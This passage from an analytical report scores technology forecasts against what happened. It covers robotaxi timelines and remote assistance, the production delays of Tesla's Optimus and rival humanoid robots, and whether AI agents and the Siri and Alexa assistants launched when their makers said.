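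Comparisons between the companies can mislead too. In October Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin in a week, compared with 406,000 for Waymo. But Tesla's figure was for its latest and best week, while Waymo's was a weekly average from April to June (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in that quarter, and Tesla's best week was 558,000.

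### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, when many executives expected driverless cars within two or three years, Rodney Brooks published a table of his own predictions and promised to score them every January until 2050. He labelled each one "BY" a year, meaning the event will happen by then, "NET" a year, meaning no earlier than then, or "NIML", meaning not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050. He scores predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

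Only one prediction in the self-driving table, that a major city will ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, has a BY date. The others are all NET (no earlier than) or NIML (not in my lifetime), so they can fail only if the event comes early. Marking every prediction "NET 2100" would give a perfect score for decades. Brooks's record is more impressive than that because his dates were fairly close and he marks himself down when progress is slower than he expected. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was below 9% for the first nine months of 2025, so the prediction is safe, but he calls it far too optimistic.

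No self-driving entry fell due in 2025 or 2026, so the 2026 scorecard mostly carries forward earlier verdicts:

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A public freeway has a lane reserved for driverless cars | NET 2021 | Held. It had not happened |
| Driverless taxis with fixed pick-up points in a major American city | NET 2021 | Held. Waymo's 2020 service was in Phoenix's suburbs |
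| Such taxis in 10 major American cities | NET 2025 | Held. Waymo passed 10 in 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | NET 2028 | Open |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within some area of a major city | NET 2032 | Disputed. Waymo's San Francisco service looks like this |

The prediction about 50 cities will probably hold, but the margin may be smaller than Waymo's 15 metropolitan areas suggest. One metropolitan area can contain several of the 100 biggest cities, as the Phoenix area does.

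Brooks concluded that his predictions across all fields had held up pretty well and had been slightly too optimistic. For driverless taxis, whether that is right depends on how the last row of the table is graded. He acknowledges that by 2024 Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032. He does not count this as a miss, partly because the cars can't stop everywhere a human driver could, but mainly because remote staff help them. In January 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that seem to have happened but depend on people behind the scenes. He had not mentioned remote help in his 2018 entry, so an outside grader could fairly record the prediction as eight years too pessimistic.

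Brooks's newer judgements about Tesla already look wrong. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was not on a path to a real service, and that taxis without a steering wheel were years from realistic deployment. Cybercabs were carrying passengers in two cities before the end of that year. Brooks had good reason to doubt Tesla, given its record, but many missed dates didn't mean that the product would never arrive.

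### Does remote help break the promise?

According to Brooks, people in 2018 took "self-driving car" to mean one with no driver on board and no human giving it instructions from elsewhere. Today's robotaxis can get help from remote staff when they are stuck. He says this is believed to happen every few miles, and that level 4 cars were supposed to do better. The use of remote staff also affects the business case, since removing the driver was meant to save the driver's wages.

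Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), however, describes the staff as advisers and explains that a car sends them a question, remains in charge of the driving and can reject the answer. Waymo also told a senator that it had never used remote driving on American roads, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training.

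Under SAE's standard, a car can receive remote assistance and still count as driverless, which supports Waymo on the definition. The standard, as quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), defines remote assistance as information or advice to a vehicle "in driverless operation" that has met a situation it cannot manage. But SAE only added this definition in 2021, so it doesn't show what executives had in mind in 2016.

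How often the cars need help is easier to check than it used to be. The claim that they need it "every few miles" may go back to Cruise, whose staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, as The New York Times reported in 2023. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for their figures in early 2026, and all seven refused (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). But Waymo's remote team helped cars at 161,824 stops in the third quarter, according to California data that Hubbard analysed. That is 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, and about four per 100 rides.

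This count covers only stops, so it would miss requests sent while a car was still moving. Waymo's staffing gives a rough check. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars that drove four million miles a week, or 340 miles per assistant per hour. If cars requested help every three miles, each assistant would have about 30 seconds per request, with no spare time for busy periods. If they requested it every 200 miles, each assistant would handle fewer than two requests an hour, and Waymo would seem to be paying for a lot of idle time. The true rate is probably between these two.

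The evidence on wages favours Waymo. One assistant for every 43 cars is a small fraction of the labour in an ordinary taxi fleet. Human Progress' *Waymo reveals key stat* quotes the newsletter Understanding AI, which called the number of assistants surprisingly small and important for the company's commercial prospects. Brooks is right that Waymo also has to pay other workers, including cleaners, tow-truck operators and gig workers who get about $20 for tasks like closing a door a passenger left open. Human-driven taxis don't need most of these workers, because the driver does the work.

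His argument is stronger when things go wrong. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed. Stalled cars blocked intersections and, in a small number of cases, obstructed emergency vehicles, a Waymo representative told regulators, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The car could have rejected the advice but followed it.

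Tesla's system is further from the original idea. The company told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. One of the crashes Tesla reported to the federal safety regulator was formally classed as involving a remote operator, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

Whether remote help breaks a promise depends on what was promised. GM and Waymo announced taxi services without drivers, and passengers eventually got them, so it seems reasonable to score those promises as late. But no company in the table has delivered a car that any buyer can own and send anywhere without supervision.

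### From demonstration to wide service

Waymo's history gives the clearest measure of how long it takes to get from a demonstration to a public service. In October 2015 a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone in one of Google's prototypes on public streets in Austin. Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public five years later, in a few suburbs. It took almost five more years to reach its fifth city, and then little more than a year to go from five to 15. Tesla took about ten years to get from a video of a car driving itself, released in October 2016, to its first sustained service without safety monitors, in 2026. An engineer later testified that the video was staged.

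The early demonstrations misled people because a demonstration has to work only once. A car that makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles on average would complete a 10-mile demonstration without one 99% of the time. A fleet of these cars driving four million miles a week would make 4,000 serious mistakes in that week. Cars have to become thousands of times more reliable to go from such a demonstration to a fleet that size, and almost none of that improvement is visible in a video.

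Long road trips followed the same pattern. In 2015 a car built by the supplier Delphi crossed the United States and drove itself for 99% of the distance. Musk promised a crossing with no human driving for 2017, but no Tesla owner reported one without interventions until the end of 2025, and that owner watched from the driver's seat throughout.

Later entrants may need less time to expand. Waymo took more than four years after its public opening to reach 1,500 cars, while Tesla went from about a dozen to more than 1,300 in 18 months. Both fleets are still tiny compared with ordinary traffic. Waymo's 3.9 million miles a week are about 0.006% of the miles Americans drive.

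Waymo's next large test is expanding its fleet. It aims for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Waymo and Jaguar had earlier given the same figure of 20,000 for about 2022. From February to October 2026 the fleet grew by roughly 125 cars a month, and reaching 20,000 on time would take about 1,100 a month. Waymo's good record on opening cities is little evidence of whether it can grow that fast, because a new city can open with a few dozen cars.

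## Have humanoid robots arrived on schedule?

Tesla has missed most of its dates for humanoid robots, as it did with self-driving cars. A few other makers have met theirs, but they promised less, and many of their customers did not need a robot that could do a person's job.

### Tesla's promises

Elon Musk announced Tesla's robot, now called Optimus, in August 2021. The table lists the main promises since then. Slip factors marked "if" assume that Tesla meets its current date.

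| Announced | Promise | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021, Tesla event | A prototype, "probably" | 2022 | Met. Tesla showed one in September 2022 | 0.8 |
| April 2022, factory opening | Production of the first version, "hopefully" | 2023 | Missed. Tesla reported production at Fremont, California, in October 2026, of a later version | About 2.6 |
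| September 2022, Tesla event | Ready to take orders in three to five years | September 2027 at the latest | Open. Tesla is not taking orders | None yet |
| April 2024, earnings call | Useful work in Tesla's own factory | End of 2024 | Missed. Musk said in January 2026 that there was still no material use | More than 2.6 |
| April 2024, earnings call | Sales to outsiders, which "may" be possible | End of 2025 | Missed. Musk now expects deliveries around the end of 2027 | 2.2, if met |
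| June 2024, shareholder meeting | A thousand or more robots working at Tesla | 2025 | Missed | More than 1 |
| January 2025, earnings call | About 10,000 robots built | End of 2025 | Missed | Perhaps 2 |
| January 2025, earnings call | Deliveries to other companies, "maybe" | Second half of 2026 | Musk now expects them around the end of 2027 | 1.5, if met |
| October 2025, earnings call | Version 3 unveiled | February or March 2026 | Missed. The date moved to the summer, and then became uncertain | More than 1.5 |
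| October 2025, earnings call | Start of a line designed for a million robots a year | End of 2026 | Met. Early production had begun by October | About 0.8 |

Tesla kept its promises about a prototype and starting a production line, but not those that required large numbers of robots or robots that did useful work.

Many reports of Musk's forecast of 10,000 robots for 2025 left out his qualification. On the January 2025 call, he described 10,000 as the internal plan for the year and said Tesla would probably not reach it. He expected several thousand, and he was confident that they would be doing useful things by December. Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*, for example, repeats the 10,000 without the qualification. "Several thousand" is the fairer test, and Tesla missed that too. It published no total for the year, but the research firm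 Omdia put its 2025 shipments at about 150. Since Tesla had no outside customers, that figure presumably covers robots for its own use.

Tesla may reach 10,000 robots about a year late. According to Tangermann, the technology news site The Information reported that output rose from a few dozen robots in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August. If "several hundred" means 300 to 500 and the pace holds, Tesla will build 6,600 to 11,000 robots in the last five months of the year. The slip factor for the quantity would then be about 2, but the part of the forecast about useful work would still be unmet.

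Musk conceded on the January 2026 earnings call that Optimus was still in the research phase and that Tesla was not using it in its factories in a material way, although some robots had done basic tasks there as practice. Eighteen months earlier, he had expected at least a thousand Optimus robots to be at work by then.

Version 3 was the design Tesla intended to mass-produce. In October 2025 Musk said it would be "so real that you'll need to poke it", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), and set the unveiling for February or March 2026. Longport noted after the same call that Tesla had originally planned mass production for 2025. The unveiling then slipped to July or August, and later reports said Tesla might release a video first. In October 2026 Musk promised a video within a month or two that would show the robot doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance.

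Musk's estimate of when Tesla would sell robots to outside customers slipped by about two years in the 30 months to October 2026. In April 2024 he thought that Tesla might sell them within 20 months. In October 2026 he expected the first deliveries around the end of 2027, about 14 months away, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

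Musk's most cautious forecast has held up best. In September 2022 he gave a range of three to five years, which ends in September 2027, so he will have been right if Tesla opens orders a few months before its first deliveries. His later forecasts were much less accurate, even though the robot was further along when he made them.

### Late 2026 or late 2027?

Tesla held its 2026 shareholder meeting on 3 December, and Chinese reports disagree about when Musk expects a useful robot in large-scale production. *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2026. *特斯拉股东会实录* (史, 2026), which includes a partial transcript, gives the fourth quarter of 2027.

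The later date is correct. KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* quotes Musk as expecting "a very useful robot", and one made at scale, "in roughly Q4 of next year". He said this in December 2026, so he meant October to December 2027. The earlier date would have left Tesla four weeks to finish a robot whose hands Musk had said in October were not ready. The article with the wrong date is labelled as AI-generated, and its next paragraph gives the fourth quarter of "next year" instead.

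The new target will be hard to grade because "very useful" is vague and Musk attached no number to "at scale". Tesla hopes to exceed 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026, and the Fremont line is meant to reach about 20,000 a week eventually. A year from now, Tesla could describe almost any rate between those two as production at scale.

Musk also said at the meeting that Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with his statements in October. He expected then that the first outside customers would be companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs, and he told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. Both forecasts could hold if a few robots went to the homes of Musk's friends, but households that want to buy one can't rely on the one-year timeline,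 and Tesla hasn't announced a price.

### Capacity and output

Tesla designed the Fremont line for a capacity of a million robots a year and had installed most of it by October 2026. Capacity is what a factory could make if every machine ran at its designed speed and no parts were missing. Actual output in August was several hundred robots a week, about 2% of the designed capacity. Even 1,000 a week would be only about 5%.

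Musk said in October that reaching 20,000 a week would take at least a year because parts of the design were still changing. If output in August was 400 a week, Tesla would have to double it about every two and a half months to reach 20,000 by late October 2027, the earliest date consistent with his remark. Output grew much faster than that between the spring and August of 2026, but going from dozens of robots to hundreds is easier than from thousands to tens of thousands, since a small batch doesn't strain suppliers.

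Tesla's October quarterly report was less specific than Musk. Tesla left the capacity entry for Optimus blank and disclosed no output, orders or sales, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu. Tesla did report that it had built its first production-quality humanoids, so some of the several hundred a week that The Information counted in August may have fallen short of that standard.

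Most of these robots aren't going to customers. Tesla uses them for testing and collecting data, and it plans to send 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks at its Optimus Academy. At 1,000 a week, building enough robots for the Academy alone would take 10 to 20 weeks. Tesla could build tens of thousands of robots in 2027 and deliver hardly any, so a production figure is poor evidence that customers will get theirs on time.

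Tesla is building a second production line in Texas with a long-term goal of 10 million robots a year. Musk predicts that Optimus will eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, but Tesla currently reports no revenue from it.

### What is holding Optimus back

Musk and his engineers have been fairly open about the causes of delay, starting with the hand. It has to be soft enough to pick up a delicate object, but the hand and its sensors also have to survive constant use. Unlike human skin, a worn robot finger can't repair itself, so someone has to replace it. According to The Information, Tesla has been developing a glove with touch sensors that workers can swap quickly, instead of building the sensors into the hand.

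Wear also affects the rest of the machine. Musk said in October that Tesla had to make sure the robot did not wear out after a month of use. A robot that grasps something every ten seconds around the clock closes its hand about 260,000 times a month, while a demonstration may need only a few dozen grasps. As with the early self-driving videos, a good demonstration is almost no evidence of how long the machine will last.

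Tesla's Chinese rival XPeng found the same problem independently. Its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said in November 2025 that a robot hand lasted only about a month when XPeng tried using it to tighten screws in a factory. The company decided to start with easier jobs.

Gears are another problem. Optimus needs custom ones, and a Tesla engineer said on the October call that there were still concerns about their reliability. A million robots would also need 14 million harmonic drives, the compact precision gear units in a robot's joints, or about six times current world output, according to 克雷西 (2026), in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！马斯克：全球没对手*. If those figures are right, that output would be enough for about 170,000 robots a year. Tesla says it is inventing faster ways to cut gears, and Musk claimed more than a tenfold improvement for some of them.

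Optimus has about 10,000 parts, almost all of them new designs. A carmaker can buy many parts from suppliers who already make something similar, but Tesla has to make most of the robot's parts itself or teach a supplier how. A robot can't leave the factory with a part missing, so the slowest supplier limits the whole line. If each of 10,000 parts independently had a 99.99% chance of being in stock in a given week, all of them would be in stock in only about 37% of weeks. Real factories hold spare stock, and shortages aren't independent, but this is roughly why Musk says mass production is 10 to 100 times as hard as designing a prototype.

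The last problem is AI. Tesla trained its driving software on data from millions of customers' cars, and no such fleet of robots exists. The Academy is meant to fill that gap, but Tesla has to build the robots before it can run the Academy. The Information reported in September that the robots could take days to learn a basic task, even after hundreds of thousands of hours of training data. Musk said in October that the AI's architecture still needed work. Tesla also plans to give the robot a new chip, AI5, around April 2027, so a delay to the chip could delay the robot.

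Some roboticists think the human shape is a mistake. RJ Scaringe, who runs the carmaker Rivian and chairs a company that builds factory robots, told CNN that every additional direction in which a robot can move requires another motor, actuator, gearbox and motor drive. His company's robots have no legs because factory floors are flat. He is selling a rival product, so he isn't neutral, but his argument fits Tesla's troubles with gears and parts. Roboticists have also long observed that walking and grasping are harder for computers than many tests of intelligence, which is known as Moravec's paradox.

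These causes mostly involve hardware, and faster progress in AI would not remove them. A much better model could shorten training and might help engineers design a better hand, but building gear factories and finding out whether a hand lasts a year would still take time.

### Other makers

Omdia estimated that makers worldwide shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese companies shipped most of them, led by AgiBot with about 5,200 and Unitree with 4,200. The American companies Figure, Agility and Tesla shipped about 150 each. These counts are rough, and Unitree said it had actually shipped more than 5,500.

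| Maker | Dated promise | Result | Main work or planned use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTech (China) | 500 industrial humanoids delivered in 2025 | Kept. It had delivered more than 500 by December | Moving and sorting goods in factories, and producing training data |
| AgiBot (China) | Up to 5,000 robots built in 2025 | Kept. The 5,000th came off the line in December | Reception, entertainment, data collection and some factory work |
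| Unitree (China) | 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 | Due at the end of December 2026 | Research, teaching and performances |
| Agility (US) | First robots to customers in 2024, announced in 2023 | Kept. Paid warehouse work began in June 2024 | Carrying plastic crates |
| Figure (US) | A possible 100,000 robots over four years, announced in early 2025 | Due in early 2029 | Loading metal parts in a car factory |
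| 1X (Norway and US) | First deliveries to American homes in 2026, announced in October 2025 | Due at the end of December 2026 | Household chores, with remote operators for hard ones |
| Boston Dynamics (US, owned by Hyundai) | Work in Hyundai's Georgia car factory from 2028, announced in January 2026 | Due in 2028 | Putting car parts in order for assembly |
| XPeng (China) | Mass production by the end of 2026, announced in November 2025 | Due at the end of December 2026 | Guiding visitors and helping customers in showrooms |

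The three kept promises were all due within about 15 months, and none required more than a few thousand robots. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts in general also do better over short horizons. UBTech and AgiBot were already producing robots when they set their targets, and AgiBot had built its thousandth in January 2025. It is easier for a company to make more of an existing product than to finish inventing one.

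AgiBot's result also depends on what counts as a humanoid. Of its first 5,000 robots, 1,412 were wheeled models. If the promise meant 5,000 walking robots, AgiBot met 72% of it.

Agility's promise was the most demanding of the three in one respect, because a customer had to pay for the work. Its robot, Digit, started work at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, and by November 2025 it had moved more than 100,000 crates there, or roughly 280 per working day. That is a light load for a warehouse, but Digit was doing a real job at a customer's site on schedule. Agility's plan for mass production is less advanced. The company announced its Oregon factory in 2023 with an eventual capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, and Omdia's figure of 150 robots would be about 1.5% of that.

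Figure has a similar gap. In March 2025 it announced a factory whose first production line could build up to 12,000 robots a year, but it shipped about 150 that year. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, described delivering 100,000 by early 2029 as possible but did not commit to it. To reach that number, Figure would have to average more than 30,000 a year from 2026 onward, well over twice the first line's capacity.

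Figure's work for BMW is better evidence than the forecast. Figure says its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at BMW's factory in South Carolina over 11 months in 2025. They ran for about 1,250 hours, roughly what a full-time employee works in eight months. Figure then replaced that model with a new one. The trial showed that a humanoid could do one repetitive task on a production line for months, but it didn't show that BMW would save money by buying more.

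1X has missed one target. In March 2025 its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said it would test its robot, Neo, in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of that year. By late October the company was only starting to take orders, at $20,000 each, for delivery in 2026. Buyers had to accept that a remote employee might see through the robot's cameras and steer it through chores it had not learned. Under the definitions used for robotaxis, that steering would count as more than advice, so delivering Neo in 2026 would fulfil the promise of a product but not of an autonomous housekeeper.

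Boston Dynamics has set some of the slowest timelines, despite having worked on walking robots for decades. It tested its Atlas robot at Hyundai's Georgia factory in 2025 and in January 2026 unveiled a version for sale. All the robots planned for 2026 were to go to a Hyundai training centre and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Hyundai expects Atlas to start sequencing parts in 2028 and to start assembly only in 2030. It also plans a factory able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. Musk told investors in October that nobody was close to Tesla, but Lambert judged XPeng and Boston Dynamics to be at least as far along.

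### Who is buying?

Unitree sells so many humanoids partly because they don't have to do what Tesla wants Optimus to do. Its best-known model, the G1, is about 1.3 metres tall and went on sale in 2024 from $16,000. The basic version has no dexterous hands, so Unitree could start selling it without solving the problem that has delayed Optimus most. A university studying walking or a theatre that wants a dancing robot doesn't need one with working fingers.

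Unitree said that all the humanoids it sold in 2024 went to research, education and consumer uses. In the first nine months of 2025, research and education accounted for nearly three quarters of its humanoid revenue, according to its share prospectus. These sales are weak evidence that humanoids are ready for factories.

UBTech aims at factories more directly, and carmakers and electronics firms have tried its Walker robots. But several of its largest orders in 2025 came from data-collection centres, some with local government backing, which buy robots because they can't yet do the work. People there guide the robots through tasks to produce training data. A UBTech executive told the Financial Times that its robots in factories were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain jobs such as stacking boxes. That might be enough for some employers. A robot that works 20 hours a day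 at 40% of a person's speed does as much as a person does in eight hours, provided it rarely breaks down or needs help.

Robot makers are also among their own main customers. Tesla keeps most of its robots, Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics and will use Atlas in its factories, and XPeng planned to put its first robots in its showrooms. This is a sensible way to test a new machine, but it lets a maker announce a deployment without persuading any outsider that the robot is worth its price. An order from an unrelated factory is stronger evidence that it is, and a second order from the same factory is stronger still.

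Investors put about $3 billion into humanoid companies in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. The publication had predicted that investment would fade because the companies would struggle to find paying uses. It says it was wrong about investment but considers the doubts about commercial use unresolved. It is watching whether customers renew contracts, how many hours the robots work and how often people have to step in. Figure's valuation rose from $2.6 billion to $39 billion in 19 months, and it shipped about 150 robots in the year it reached the higher valuation. When companies can raise this much money while delivering few robots, they lose little by announcing dates that are too early.

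## Did AI agents and assistants arrive when their makers said?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'". Because he said "may" and gave no probability, nothing that happened in 2025 could have proved him wrong. But he also wrote that agents would "materially change the output of companies", an effect that other people can look for.

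He didn't say how many companies he meant. On a generous reading, a few software firms would be enough. If he meant companies in general, the change should show up in business surveys. His colleague Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, hedged less, saying 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

### Release, reliable performance and wide use

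A product's arrival can mean that its maker has released it, that it works reliably, or that many of its intended users have adopted it. These events can be years apart. Makers mostly promise a release because they control its timing, but a customer who wants an agent to book a hotel room needs it to work reliably.

AI agents did arrive in 2025. OpenAI launched Operator, which uses a web browser, in January. Anthropic previewed Claude Code, which writes and edits software, in February. OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, in May, followed in July by ChatGPT Agent, which could research a question, browse websites and fill in forms. OpenClaw, a free agent that people can run on their own computers, appeared in November. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which applies Claude Code's methods to ordinary office files.

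Performance was much more uneven. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that agents had failed to live up to the promises. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought the industry had been overpredicting and preferred to speak of the "Decade of the Agent". If Karpathy is right, something promised within one year could take as long as ten, a slip factor of 10.

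Newport accepted that coding agents worked well but complained that nothing equivalent had appeared for other kinds of work. He described Claude Code and Codex as successes of "previous years", but both agents came out in 2025 (OpenAI had used the name Codex for an older model). The best evidence for Altman's hope therefore comes from 2025 itself. One of Newport's readers replied in roughly this way, writing that 2025 had been the year of coding agents and not of agents in general. Another, a software developer, said that almost everything about the job had changed in a few years.

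Developers can misjudge how much AI tools help them. METR, a research group that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, and when METR tried to run a follow-up, some developers declined because they didn't want to work without AI.

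Programming probably came first because an agent can run its own code and see whether it fails. An agent can't test a hotel booking this way, and may not learn that it chose the wrong date until the customer complains. Another of Newport's readers pointed out that there is also more money in selling tools to software companies than in helping people reserve hotels.

Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, told Newport that agents built on language models would never deliver what their makers had promised. That claim was already risky for coding, and it looks worse now. By August 2026 agents were settling open questions in mathematics and could finish much longer software tasks than they could a year earlier. Newport's verdict on general-purpose agents was fair for 2025 but doesn't describe the agents of late 2026.

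### Business use, output and employment

The U.S. Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and the share of firms saying yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. In November the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Much of that increase must come from the new wording, since a firm that uses AI only for customer service might have answered "no" before.

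Growth was slow after the change. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. Large firms use AI more, and Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found a share of 32% when they weighted firms by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

By these figures, agents could have changed the output of at most about 18% of firms at the end of 2025. The true share was presumably far lower, because a company counts as using AI even if just one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot.

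Other surveys give much higher figures. In November 2025, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Both results can be right, because large firms employ a disproportionate share of workers and employees may use a chatbot their employer doesn't know about.

Firms have been fairly good at forecasting their own adoption of AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the beginning of 2025 about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and actual use was in line with that by the end of June. Around the turn of the year, firms expected 22% to be using AI six months later, but by early May the share had not gone above 20%. That error is still small compared with those in many makers' announcements, and buyers have less to gain than makers from exaggerating.

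The evidence is weaker for Altman's test, which was whether output would change materially. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years, which few people would call a material change even if it had all come in 2025.

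The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in American payroll records a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall began in late 2022, more than two years before these agents came out, so it can't show that agents joined the workforce in 2025. Chatbots may have contributed to it, and so may other changes in hiring.

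Altman was right if his claim is read generously, because agents changed how some software companies produced their main product. But his date was too early for the claim most listeners probably heard. The surveys don't yet show whether companies in general passed the test in 2026, because agents have improved faster than new statistics have come out.

### Siri and Alexa+

Apple and Amazon both showed a much improved voice assistant long before they could release it. When Apple (2024) introduced its Apple Intelligence software on 10 June, it described a Siri that could use personal information on the owner's phone. Someone could ask "When is Mom's flight landing?" and Siri would find the flight in a message and check its arrival time. Apple said a test version of Apple Intelligence would come out that autumn and some features would follow "over the course of the next year".

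In March 2025 Apple said the personalised Siri features would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them "in the coming year". The Apple commentator John Gruber published the statement in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (Daring Fireball, 2025) and explained that Apple's years run from one June developer conference to the next. He told readers they could "bank on" the features arriving in the next major version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, but they missed that version too.

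The length of a delay depends on which deadline it is measured from. In February 2026 the news site AppleInsider called Siri more than a year and a half late, which implies a deadline of about autumn 2024. Apple's original wording set the deadline at roughly June 2025, so Siri was then about eight months late.

On 8 June 2026 Apple (2026) announced the assistant again, now called Siri AI. Developers could test it the same day, and MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026) reported that the public release would come in the autumn. Apple released it on 14 September, as promised in June. The slip factor is about 2.3 for the 2024 promise and 1.5 for the March 2025 promise, or 1.2 if Gruber was right about Apple's calendar.

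The release left Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the European Union, which Apple blamed on the bloc's competition rules for digital platforms in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). Apple disclosed this on the day of the June announcement, so the release still matched the scope it had announced. But Europeans who bought an iPhone because of the 2024 presentation are still waiting for the new Siri on that phone.

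Amazon's first date was much more ambitious. In September 2023 its head of devices, David Limp, showed reporters an Alexa that could hold a conversation. Amazon's written announcement said only that American customers would get a preview "soon". In an interview, Limp promised a free preview to anybody with an Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, "by the end of the year" (Rev's *Amazon Rolls Out Generative A.I. Alexa Transcript* (2023)). Constellation Research's *Amazon's new Alexa devices get new LLM, generative AI spin* reported that the assistant would roll out in early 2024. The preview and the full rollout may have been separate plans, but a customer who read all three accounts could easily have been confused.

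Amazon's new Alexa did not arrive on time. Goldman (2024) interviewed more than a dozen former employees for *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*, and one said the new model had failed Amazon's own criteria for a launch. It sometimes made things up, and Amazon also had to make sure it could still do what the old Alexa did well, such as switching on the lights. One scientist said managers wanted tasks finished in two days or a week when they could not be done that quickly. Amazon called the former employees' information dated and disputed several of their claims.

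Amazon (2025) tried again in February 2025 with Alexa+, which it said would start rolling out in the United States "in the next few weeks" and then in waves. Early access began in March, but customers had to join a waiting list or own certain devices. Amazon opened the service to all American customers on 4 February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026).

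The two assistants took almost the same time to get from first presentation to general release, about 27 months for Siri and 28 for Alexa. Their slip factors are very different, at 2.3 for Siri and about 8.5 for Alexa, because Amazon's date was far less realistic. Limp had allowed just over three months, while Apple had allowed about a year.

Reliability problems contributed a lot to both delays. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in June 2025 that the first version of the new Siri had worked but not well enough for customers, so Apple rebuilt it on a different design. Reliability is harder to achieve when a task has several steps. To answer the flight question, Siri has to find the right message, pick out the right flight and look up its current status. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, about one answer in seven is wrong.

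Early opinions of the finished Siri differ. After a month with the test version, Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, was delighted, while Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, found it practical but plain. Both reviews suggest that Apple released a working product, though neither gives a measured error rate.

Use is harder to judge. Amazon (2026) reports that tens of millions of people joined early access to Alexa+ and that customers interact with it more than twice as much as with the old Alexa. Many of those customers had asked to try it, so they were probably keener than the average Echo owner. Someone who only sets timers with Alexa+ isn't really using an agent. It can also order takeaway food, reserve a restaurant table and book a ride, but Amazon has not published how often people use it for these tasks.

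### Which launches kept their dates

Siri and Alexa are famous partly because they were late. The table adds some launches that attracted less attention.

| Company and date | Promise | Deadline | Result | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
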